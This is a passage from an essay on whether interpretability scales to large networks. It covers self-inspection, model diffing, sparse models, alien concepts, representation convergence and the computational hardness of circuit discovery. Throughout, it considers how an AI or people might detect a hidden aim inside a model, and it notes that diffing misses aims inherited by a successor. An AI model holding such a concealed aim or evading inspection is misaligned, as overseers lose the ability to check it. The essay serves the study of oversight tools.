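The counts do not rise steadily with size in either family, and Qwen2.5's are much lower throughout. Venkatesh attributes the lower counts to weights shared between heads, but acknowledges that the families also differ in training data and method. Most of the largest current models also share weights between heads, so they may be easier to study than expected for their size.

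However, a low count does not guarantee an easy explanation. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, removing one head in the first layer ruined both the choice of names and the recall of facts. Finding a part that every tested task depends on, like the transistors that all three games needed in the microprocessor study, does not explain how the model chooses between Mary and John.

More detailed methods still require a lot of computing. According to Barez and colleagues, training the replacement network for attribution graphs can take thousands of hours on graphics chips for a model with 9 billion weights, and they consider it infeasible for the largest models. None of this gives a value for *a*, because nobody has fully explained several language models of different sizes and compared the effort.

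### Whether a network would need a larger one to understand itself

Some people doubt that a network could study itself. They argue that to represent itself completely, it would need room for the whole network plus room for whatever does the studying, so it would have to be larger than itself. A larger network could study it, but understanding that network would take a still larger one, and so on without end. Superposition seems to make the problem worse because it packs extra features into the network.

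The objection is right that a network cannot run a full copy of itself inside itself. Suppose a network can hold 1,000 numbers in its activations at once and needs all of them to do its work. A running copy would take up all 1,000, leaving none for observing the copy. A complete copy would also have to contain a running copy of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on.

There is a separate limit on predicting one's own outputs, and greater intelligence does not remove it. Suppose someone asks an AI, "Will your answer to this question be no?" and accepts only yes or no. If the AI answers yes, it has predicted that it will answer no, and if it answers no, it has predicted that it will answer yes, so it is wrong either way.

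Mathematicians call the general form of this a diagonal argument. Suppose a program P could take a description of any system, together with any input, and always predict correctly whether the system will answer yes or no. Someone could then build a system D that takes a description of a system, uses P to predict how that system would respond to its own description, and gives the opposite answer. Given its own description, D would give the opposite of the answer P predicts. P would therefore be wrong about D, so no program can correctly predict every system.

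This means a system cannot predict all of its own outputs, but it might still understand itself. D, for example, is easy to understand, and anyone who has read its design knows why it contradicts the prediction. Humans face the same limit, since a person who hears a prediction about what they will do next can often do something else. The problem also arises only if the system receives the prediction about itself. An AI can write down a prediction, run a separate copy of itself that has not received it, and compare the prediction with the copy's output.

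An interpreter can study its own network by saving a frozen copy of its weights and examining it piece by piece. Most interpretability research does not require it to run a copy of itself or predict itself perfectly. A network with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on an ordinary drive. If the interpreter reads a million weights at a time and writes its findings to files, it can get through all of them in 100,000 readings. The copy stays the same while the interpreter learns, so the work is not circular. Engineers similarly use diagrams and notes to understand a machine that nobody could hold in mind all at once.

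The remaining objection is that networks may not divide into manageable pieces. If a short summary of each piece is enough to explain the whole, an interpreter can study one piece at a time alongside summaries of the others. But if each piece depends on the details of most of the others, the summaries will leave out too much, and outside storage will not solve the problem. The densely connected neurons in ARC's network are slight evidence that some networks are like this.

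### Studying smaller predecessors

An interpreter could avoid some of the extra work by studying a smaller network and applying what it learns to the larger one. If the work of inspection grows as *N*², a network a tenth of the size takes a hundredth of the work. This helps only if the larger network works in the same way.

Sometimes the smaller network has no mechanism to study. Chinchilla gave the right letter on 68% of multiple-choice questions, but the version with 7 billion weights did so on only 26%, about the same as guessing. In other cases the mechanism is in a different layer. The head that matters most for choosing a name is in the last layer of the smallest Qwen2.5 model but the first layer of the two larger ones, so someone who had carefully mapped the smallest model would look in the wrong place in the others.

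The interpreter can still use findings from predecessors to decide what to look for in the larger network, and testing those ideas there takes much less work than starting from nothing. Predecessors help least with abilities that appear only in the successor, which may be the ones an AI most needs to check.

### Examining only what changed

When a program is updated, software developers read the lines that changed instead of rereading the whole program. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) proposes doing the same with AI models, because each new model is too complex to analyse from scratch. If a new version shares 95% of its features with an old version that people already understand, only the other 5% need new explanations.

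Networks with different designs can't be compared weight by weight, because their weights don't correspond. A crosscoder compares their features instead. It is a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on two networks at once, with one list of features for both. Ordinary crosscoders tend to treat nearly all features as shared. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the list into features of the first network only, features of the second only, and shared features, and prevented the crosscoder from using one network's own features to reconstruct the other's activations.

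They tested this on models from different companies, which is probably harder than comparing successive versions of one model. Although the researchers didn't specify what to look for, the tool found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Changing the strength of these features changed the models' behaviour in the expected way. On artificial data with known differences, the divided list recovered more of them than an ordinary crosscoder, but usually also produced more false alarms. They consider this a good trade-off for safety work, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one.

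An interpreter can sometimes find differences between models without looking inside them. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A method based on sparse autoencoders and a simpler one that used a language model both found that the newer version produced more tables. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The two methods were about equally accurate. The simpler method is an easy way to find changes that show up in ordinary answers, but it would probably miss a behaviour whose trigger never came up.

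Comparing versions of a network saves less work when interactions between its parts matter. If 50 of 1,000 parts change, only 5% of the parts are different, but nearly 10% of the pairs include at least one changed part. An unchanged part may also have a different effect if a changed part starts using its output.

The more serious weakness is that a comparison does not reveal what both versions have in common. If the old version has a hidden aim that nobody found, and the new one inherits it, the aim will not appear among the differences. An AI checking its successor against itself would have the same problem with any part of its own network it had not understood. The method therefore works best if someone has thoroughly explained at least one earlier version, which nobody has yet done for a large language model.

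### Training networks that are easier to read

Another option is to make the network under study simpler. In an ordinary network, nearly every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models without most of these connections by keeping only the largest weights after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. With fewer connections, a network has less opportunity to spread a concept over many neurons.

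The models learned to write Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 small tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough to trace completely. One neuron activates at any opening quotation mark. Another neuron's signal is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to choose the matching closing mark.

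One circuit in the readable model determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this mechanism that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model underestimate how deeply the list was nested. The model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, which are much harder to read.

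Gao and colleagues needed about one researcher-day to work out each of the three circuits they studied by hand, and they chose those circuits because they looked simple. Even in the sparse models, some concepts remained spread across several neurons. The team also warns that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as an ordinary model of the same ability. With a fixed budget, the sparse model would therefore be much weaker. The researchers expect improvements but do not think sparse models will ever be as efficient as ordinary ones, partly because of how computer hardware works.

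Widening a sparse model while holding the number of non-zero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to interpret. But the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than the billions in a commercial model.

Small circuits for chosen tasks also leave most of a network unexplained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studies randomly chosen weights instead. It sets each one to zero and records where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes short rules for when the weight matters. In a model trained on simple stories, for example, one weight matters around words such as "called" and "shouted".

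To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where it should matter according to the rule, and then only where it should not. A reliable rule recovers at least three quarters of the weight's effect in the first case and at most a quarter in the second. On new text, 15% of the non-zero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models had reliable rules. In the model trained on stories, the share was 9.6%, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary network of the same design. Sparsity helped, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights in each sparse model still had no reliable rule of this kind.

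Sparse networks might also help explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with small components, called bridges, that convert its activations into those of an existing ordinary model and back. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single. When they used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, it became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. Both models had only four layers, so this is an early result. For the largest models, they suggest training a sparse counterpart on a narrow but important subject such as deception, which would take less compute than covering everything the model does.

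A less drastic approach has already reached a larger scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes models with an added module that represents concepts people can understand. The largest, Steerling, has 8 billion weights. Across a thousandfold range of computing, all four interpretability measures improved as the models grew, and the module only slightly changed how quickly ability improved with more computing. If the measures kept improving, larger models of this kind would be easier to interpret, at least in the respects measured. However, the module does not make every weight readable, so an interpreter looking for a hidden aim would still have to search the rest of the network.

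## Whether the concepts inside larger networks become unfamiliar, and to whom

A large network may be hard to understand both because it has many parts and because an interpreter has to recognise what each part represents. Researchers could label the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge because they already knew about the bridge. A feature for a chemical pattern that no chemist has noticed would be much harder to label, even for someone who could see exactly when it was active.

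### Olah's curve

In a 2019 graph, which Hubinger explained in his forum post, Chris Olah predicted how understandable networks would be as they improved. The curve starts high because very simple models are easy to understand. In a linear regression that predicts house prices, for example, each number has an obvious meaning, such as the amount added per square metre or per bedroom. The curve then falls because, Olah theorised, middling networks lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. Stronger networks have room for the proper concepts, so the curve rises again until about human ability. Beyond that it falls again, because the concepts are still clear but people don't have them.

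The graph was a hypothesis, and its shape wasn't based on measurements. The post supports it with one comparison, that the image-recognition network InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. Daniel Filan found this unconvincing in his later review under evhub's post. He noted that a neuron may seem to represent something familiar, but researchers didn't know how the network computed it, and that pictures generated to activate a neuron as strongly as possible can look like nothing recognizable. He also distinguished between a network having a familiar concept and researchers being able to find it. People's concepts are easy for other people to understand, yet neuroscientists can't recover them in detail from the brain's wiring and chemistry.

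Later evidence gives little support to the rising part of the curve. In the test by Zimmermann and colleagues, no newer network was easier to read than GoogLeNet, which is another name for InceptionV1. The nine networks' accuracy at recognising images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to read, and they were somewhat harder when people had synthetic images as examples instead of real photographs. The test did not include AlexNet, so Olah's original comparison may still be right.

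The second fall has better support, at least in vision. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared hundreds of image networks with recordings from monkeys' brains. As networks became more accurate, their activations at first predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons better. On one benchmark, this continued until networks reached about 70% accuracy and explained roughly half of the variation in the responses. Beyond that point, more accurate networks predicted the responses less well. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classifies images better than people do, predicted them no better than a small network from 2019.

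Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of an image that helped them recognise an object. The most accurate networks relied increasingly on other features, such as background textures and watermarks. These measurements show how much a network resembles a primate, which is not quite the same as how hard it is to understand. Using a watermark to recognise a dog is odd, but anyone can understand it once they know. The divergence was also avoidable. When the researchers trained networks to use the same image regions as people, the networks became better at predicting the responses of the monkeys' neurons.

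The evidence from chess networks is mixed. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a network that plays at grandmaster level. In the early layers, simple tests on the activations detected some concepts with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically dropped to between 50% and 65%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers process positions in an alien way. A more mundane explanation is that the last layers have to choose a move, and the network may no longer need to store the fact that a knight is well placed once it has used it. The decline is also between layers of one network, so it doesn't show that human concepts become harder to detect as networks get stronger.

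AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) could still read many human chess concepts from its activations. A network can evidently become superhuman and still represent concepts people know, though it may also learn some that are unfamiliar to them.

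*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* uses Olah's curve to predict that everyday concepts will stay familiar, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use. It predicts that concepts in physics and mathematics are more likely to change. People still use the ancient Greeks' concept of a dog, but have replaced their concepts of matter and motion. The essay also predicts that an advanced AI will invent specialised concepts for new activities, as people did when they invented chess. The image networks give some reason to doubt the first prediction, because even for dogs a network can use cues that people ignore. But some of those cues, such as watermarks, only help on a particular collection of photographs, so they would be less useful to a network that had to recognise dogs everywhere.

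### Whether other networks share the concepts

Hubinger suggested that the final fall might happen only because the reader is human. A concept that is alien to people might be ordinary to an AI that learned from similar data. An AI would have this advantage only if separately trained networks arrive at similar concepts. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

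To test this, researchers show the same items to two networks and compare how each one arranges them. One measure uses nearest neighbours. Suppose the items are pictures of a dog, a wolf, a cat, a car and a lorry. In one network, the two activations closest to the dog's are those for the wolf and the cat. In the other they are those for the wolf and the car. The networks agree on one neighbour out of two, so the score for the dog is 0.5, and the overall score is the average for all five pictures. With *k* neighbours and *n* items, unrelated networks would score on average

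*k* / (*n* − 1)

Here that is 2/4, so a score of 0.5 means nothing. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 pictures, chance would give only 1%.

Other measures compare the whole arrangement, including how far apart the items are. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that these global measures favour large networks for two reasons unrelated to shared concepts. The score expected by chance grows with the ratio of activations in a layer to test items, so wide networks look alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer networks offer 2,304.

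Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that one network's representation of a dog might be paired with the other's representation of a lorry. They recalculated the scores many times on shuffled data and counted only similarity above those scores. Most of the global convergence disappeared. Networks, even image and language networks, still converged on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. On this account, networks become more similar in which things they represent as alike, without closely matching in the degree of likeness.

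The dispute continues. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the global trend can vanish because of how the correction treats the best match between layers, and they regard global convergence as an open question.

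Even if networks arrange their inputs alike, they may use them differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They were most alike in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer. Their similarity was also highest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. On one global measure of similarity, untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. Untrained networks have no learned concepts in common, so much of the resemblance must come from their shared design. Gröger and colleagues found that this type of measure gives inflated scores, so the exact numbers mean little, but a high score clearly doesn't require shared learning.

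Convergence also helps an AI interpreter more than a human one only if networks' concepts don't converge with people's too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and includes the human brain in it. If that is right, networks' concepts should stay fairly familiar to everyone, and Olah's second fall might be shallow. The results from monkeys' brains suggest the opposite for vision. An AI would gain most if networks kept converging with one another while their concepts became less like people's, but no study described here tests both at once in networks beyond human ability.

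The explainer models that Li and colleagues trained test Hubinger's reply more directly, because they had to read another network's activations. A copy of the target network did this far better than a larger model from the same family or a model from another family. Li and colleagues also tried a method that needs no understanding. It finds the feature in the training examples that is most similar to a given activation and repeats that feature's description. On whole activations, this method scored 39 out of 100, lower than the copy but higher than either of the other two models.

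These models had all learned from large amounts of human writing, so they probably shared most of their concepts, but that wasn't enough for one to read another's activations well. Part of the problem is that their activations are in different formats. Engineers can deal with that by building a translation step, whereas a missing concept has to be learned. In the experiment, the larger network read the smaller one's activations. An AI inspecting a more capable successor would have to do the reverse, and might be unfamiliar with some of the successor's concepts as well as its format.

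### Features that change from one run to the next

If each generation of networks had the same features in a new arrangement, an interpreter could keep one dictionary of features and update it. Existing tools don't produce a consistent dictionary even for a single network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) repeatedly trained the same kind of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, changing only its random starting values. Each run produced about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared between runs. They saw the same effect in three language models, at several layers and with several types of autoencoder.

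The network was the same in every run, so the disagreement comes from the tool. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a list of features is a useful way to divide up activations, rather than the complete set that the network "truly" uses. This makes it harder to claim that a network has an alien concept, because the strange feature might be missing from the next run.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features matter little individually, and most respond to rare details of spelling or wording. Unstable features from different runs also tend to describe the same region of the activations in different ways. Suppose two neurons' activations can vary freely. One run might produce the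 directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Either pair can express every combination of the two activations, though the pairs share no direction.

This makes the 30% figure weak evidence that one network's concepts would be unfamiliar to another. Shi and colleagues studied the separate question of what happens when a network is retrained, using thousands of runs of small theoretical models. The kinds of agreement that recurred reliably depended on the training procedure and the task. A successor trained much like its predecessor should therefore be more familiar to it than one trained by a new method, and an AI company that changes its methods with every generation would lose some of that benefit.

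### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Olah guessed that AlphaGo Zero had abstractions Go players lacked, but he hoped people could learn them with effort. He expected the ideas on the downward slope to be very useful once learned, but to take more and more work to learn. Filan noted in his review that Go players had picked up new moves from strong programs, but he knew of no new Go knowledge gained by looking inside one.

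Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, managed something close to this for chess. They treated a concept as a direction *v* among AlphaZero's activations. Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected. They looked for the simplest direction, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, that satisfied

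*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at each step, where *z*⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and *z*⁻ for those along a rejected one. If these are (3, 1) and (1, 2), the direction (1, 0) passes with 3 against 1, and (0, 1) fails with 1 against 2.

To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the resulting directions, each a candidate concept, in two stages. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only new concepts, those that activations from AlphaZero's own games could express better than activations from human games. This removed 27.1%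 of the remainder, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both stages.

Many candidates were probably known ideas or quirks of a single position, so the low survival rate doesn't mean that 98% of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught. AlphaZero's games didn't look wholly foreign either. In one late layer, activations from its games varied in 8,269 independent directions, only about 5% more than the 7,857 for grandmasters' games.

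Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts and tried to find AlphaZero's move. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any label or explanation, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
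| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If studying the solutions had made no difference, and each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to improve or get worse, eight or more would have improved about 5% of the time.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. Several moves later, AlphaZero can give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without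 the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. Chess players know every element of this plan, but the combination goes against their usual principles.

The study shows that people can learn some concepts from a superhuman network, as Olah hoped. It is less certain how much they learned about these particular concepts, because a grandmaster who has seen a dozen strange solutions may simply start looking for stranger moves. The researchers checked for a similar effect in the AI student by also training it on unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

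People can also learn to use a concept without being able to explain it. Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear what exactly the puzzles for one concept have in common for AlphaZero. The best players in the world got better at predicting its moves, but nobody could write the idea down. The players could learn from examples partly because they were already chess experts, and because AlphaZero could provide a correct answer to every puzzle. An interpreter looking for unfamiliar concepts in a network that does advanced biology would need comparable expertise in biology, and checking an answer might take a laboratory experiment.

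### How far familiarity favours an AI

When humans and a superhuman AI study the same network, the AI's advantage depends on the network. Today's language models learned mostly from human writing, and many of the features researchers find in them have ordinary names, so an AI gains little from knowing more concepts than people do. The advantage should grow as networks surpass people in more fields. Human researchers would need a leading expert for each subject, and the expert would need time to learn. A superhuman AI could already have the expertise and share it among its copies. Hubinger's reply is therefore plausible for concepts, but sharing a concept with a network wouldn't be enough for the AI to know which activations represent it, just as people who share concepts can't read one another's brains.

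In the own-size comparison, the AI has to understand its own network as well as people understand today's networks. When it studies its own weights, it can use any concept the network uses, even if it can't put the concept into words. But people studying current language models also recognise much of what they find, so familiarity gives the AI at most a small advantage. The main benefit is that the AI avoids the second fall in Olah's curve.

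A successor is harder to understand. In the closest experiment, an earlier version of AlphaZero learned concepts from the final version. After 50 passes through a small set of puzzles, it reached a level on new puzzles that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. So an AI can learn some of its successor's concepts quickly, at least when the two share a design and the successor provides the answers. But the researchers kept only the concepts that the earlier version could learn, and an AI looking for a hidden aim in its successor couldn't limit its search to such concepts.

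## Hard search problems and proving that something is absent

An interpreter looking for a hidden aim in a network may not know which parts produce it or what concepts it involves, and would then have to search for them. The time some searches take grows so quickly with the size of the network that no realistic gain in speed can offset it.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can easily check a proposed group by looking up each of its 44,850 pairs. Finding such a group is hard because nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try.

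NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Fortnow's example is one of tens of thousands of equivalent problems, so either all of them have a quick method or none does.

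### Finding a small circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many of the searches interpretability researchers would like to do are NP-hard. The proofs are for multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. Language models contain blocks of this kind.

A sufficient circuit is a connected set of neurons that still gives the network's answer when researchers switch off all the other neurons. The whole network always qualifies, so the useful question is whether there is a small one. Given a network *M*, an input *x* and a limit of *u* neurons, the task is to find a circuit *C* with

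*C*(*x*) = *M*(*x*) and |*C*| ≤ *u*

where |*C*| is the number of neurons in the circuit, or to report that none exists. This version covers one input, so a single run is enough to check a proposed circuit. In a stricter version, the circuit must match the network on every possible input. That is harder still, because even the check has to rule out a mismatch anywhere. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits match a network on the test examples and then fail on others.

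The simplest method is to try every set of neurons. Each neuron is either in the set or out of it, so *n* neurons form 2ⁿ sets. Suppose human researchers have a computer that tests a billion sets a second. It can search a network of 50 neurons in about 13 days. Now suppose an AI can test sets a million times faster. Since

2ⁿ⁺²⁰ = 2²⁰ × 2ⁿ ≈ 1,000,000 × 2ⁿ

the AI can search a network of only about 70 neurons in the same time. If the work grew as *n*² instead, the same speed-up would allow a network a thousand times larger.

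When both study the same network, the AI is still a million times faster than people. But when each studies a network of its own size, an AI that relied on brute force would fall behind people if its network had more than about 20 extra neurons.

Even a search limited to small circuits can take a very long time. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 neurons from 1,000, and the first computer would need more than 8 million years to test them all. The AI would need about 8 years, but three more neurons in the circuit would multiply the work by more than half a million, cancelling most of its speed advantage. Adolfi and colleagues proved that in general the problem remains hard even when the circuit is small or the network is shallow, assuming a standard conjecture similar to P ≠ NP.

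Accepting an imperfect answer doesn't help in the general case either. No quick method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one arbitrarily close to the smallest in percentage terms. Methods that are allowed to fail occasionally have the same limits. Adolfi and colleagues found similar results for other common tasks, such as finding a few neurons whose removal changes the network's output, or a few whose activations, when copied from another run, produce a chosen output.

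Some tasks are easier. An interpreter can quickly find neurons that are active on one set of examples and inactive on another, because it only has to run the network on the examples and check which neurons are active. It can also find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron that the interpreter knows is essential.

Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and its usual answer changes when all of them are removed. The interpreter puts the neurons in any order and removes the first 500. If the answer stays the same, it tries removing the first 750. If the answer changes, it tries removing only the first 250. About ten tests like this find a point where removing one more neuron changes the answer. The neurons left just before that removal form a quasi-minimal circuit, though hundreds of them may be useless.

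A 2023 method by Conmy and colleagues tests parts one at a time and removes those whose removal has little effect. It is good at this easier task, but because it runs quickly, it is unlikely to solve the hard one. Adolfi and colleagues think this is why such methods find interesting circuits but often include unnecessary parts and give different results when the settings change.

### Why hard problems often have usable solutions

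These proofs concern the worst case. If a search is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm works on every network, including networks designed to be hard to search. But training may give the networks people want to understand a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

Software can also solve many hard problems of practical size. The one-input version of the circuit problem translates efficiently into satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Programs for satisfiability often work well in practice. No efficient translation into satisfiability is known for the version that covers every input.

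Even a small network can be hard to understand. ARC's network for lists of ten numbers has only 16 neurons, so a computer can try all 65,536 subsets of them almost instantly. People still can't fully explain the network, because finding a set of neurons doesn't tell them what the neurons compute.

By early December 2026, nobody had proved whether P equals NP. The question has been open for 55 years, and most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). A related question, whether VP equals VNP, concerns how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Scott Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on 23 November that VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had long treated as a warm-up for P ≠ NP.

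Two days later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt close. On 3 December, Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that he did not expect a person or a machine to produce one in his lifetime. Such a proof would have to rule out every possible efficient method, and he thinks nobody has a good approach.

Proving whether P = NP might change little for interpretability. If P ≠ NP, some programs could still work well on the networks that training produces. If P = NP, the polynomial-time algorithms might still be too slow to use. A practical algorithm would be a huge advance, but both humans and a superhuman AI could run it.

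A superhuman interpreter might find faster methods sooner than humans would, but it could not beat the fastest method that exists. Aaronson describes a recent example of such a limit from another area. In October, OpenAI used AI to find a way of multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers in about *n* to the power 9/4 steps, and in November it proved that no method can improve on that power.

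### Circuits with a mathematical guarantee

Researchers normally check a circuit on a sample of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead prove that a circuit matches the network throughout a continuous range of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel.

They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A program called a verifier then determines whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set amount. It calculates limits for whole ranges of values, so it doesn't need to test values one at a time. For example, if *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6, a neuron that computes 2*x* − 1 must be between −0.2 and 0.2. The verifier carries these limits through the network to the outputs.

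Hadad and colleagues tried this on small image-recognition networks from research on verifiers. They started with the whole network and removed parts one at a time, keeping each removal only if the guarantee still held. The parts were single neurons for the handwritten digits and filters (groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image) for the other three. The table compares this method with the usual one, which checks sample inputs. All the circuits with a guarantee matched the network throughout the range, and the last column gives the share of the sampled method's circuits that did.

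| Images | Parts in circuit with guarantee | Time with guarantee | Time with samples | Sampled circuits that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 19 | 50 minutes | 0.23 seconds | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 | 10 minutes | 0.31 seconds | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 30 | 17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 27.6% |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 7 | 3 minutes | 0.01 seconds | 9.5% |

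The circuits with a guarantee were only slightly larger than the others, so the main drawback of the guarantee is the time it takes. In a second experiment, where the guarantee covered changes to the neurons outside the circuit, the largest circuits had about 66 filters and took 90 minutes. A faster AI would shorten these times, but Hadad and colleagues say that verifiers are still limited for the most advanced models. The guarantees also cover only inputs close to the chosen images. A circuit could match the network perfectly on those inputs but leave out a mechanism that a very different image would trigger.

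The same study gives some evidence that hard searches can be manageable. To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues first looked for blocking sets, small groups of parts from which every working circuit must include at least one. The smallest collection that includes a member of every blocking set is the smallest working circuit, as long as adding parts never breaks a working circuit. Finding that collection is NP-hard, but existing programs often do it efficiently. In some runs, removing parts one at a time had already produced a circuit of the minimum size.

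### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even the smallest circuit may not be the only good explanation. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that uses the operation XOR, which outputs 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines six parts, and its output always equals the second input. One part copies the second input, so it is a sufficient circuit by itself. Another part copies the first input, and a third gives the XOR of the two inputs. Applying XOR to the outputs of these last two parts also gives the second input. Neither is enough alone, so this circuit has no unnecessary parts either, but it is a different explanation of the same behaviour.

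Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in a network trained to compute XOR, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried every possible circuit, and 85 gave the right answer every time. By labelling the neurons in these circuits as logical operations, they found 25 different explanations that fitted the activations exactly.

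They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly. The researchers found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to the network's neurons, and in each one, changing a step had the same effect as changing the neurons matched to it.

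For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its activation is their sum. If an interpreter counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", the neuron detects that at least one input is 1, but if the cut-off is 1.5, it detects that both are. The activations alone do not determine which cut-off is correct.

Greater ability doesn't remove this kind of ambiguity. A superhuman interpreter could list more of the explanations that fit, but if several pass every test, it has no grounds for choosing between them. Both it and people could invent stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. If the purpose is to predict or control the network, any explanation that does so reliably may be enough.

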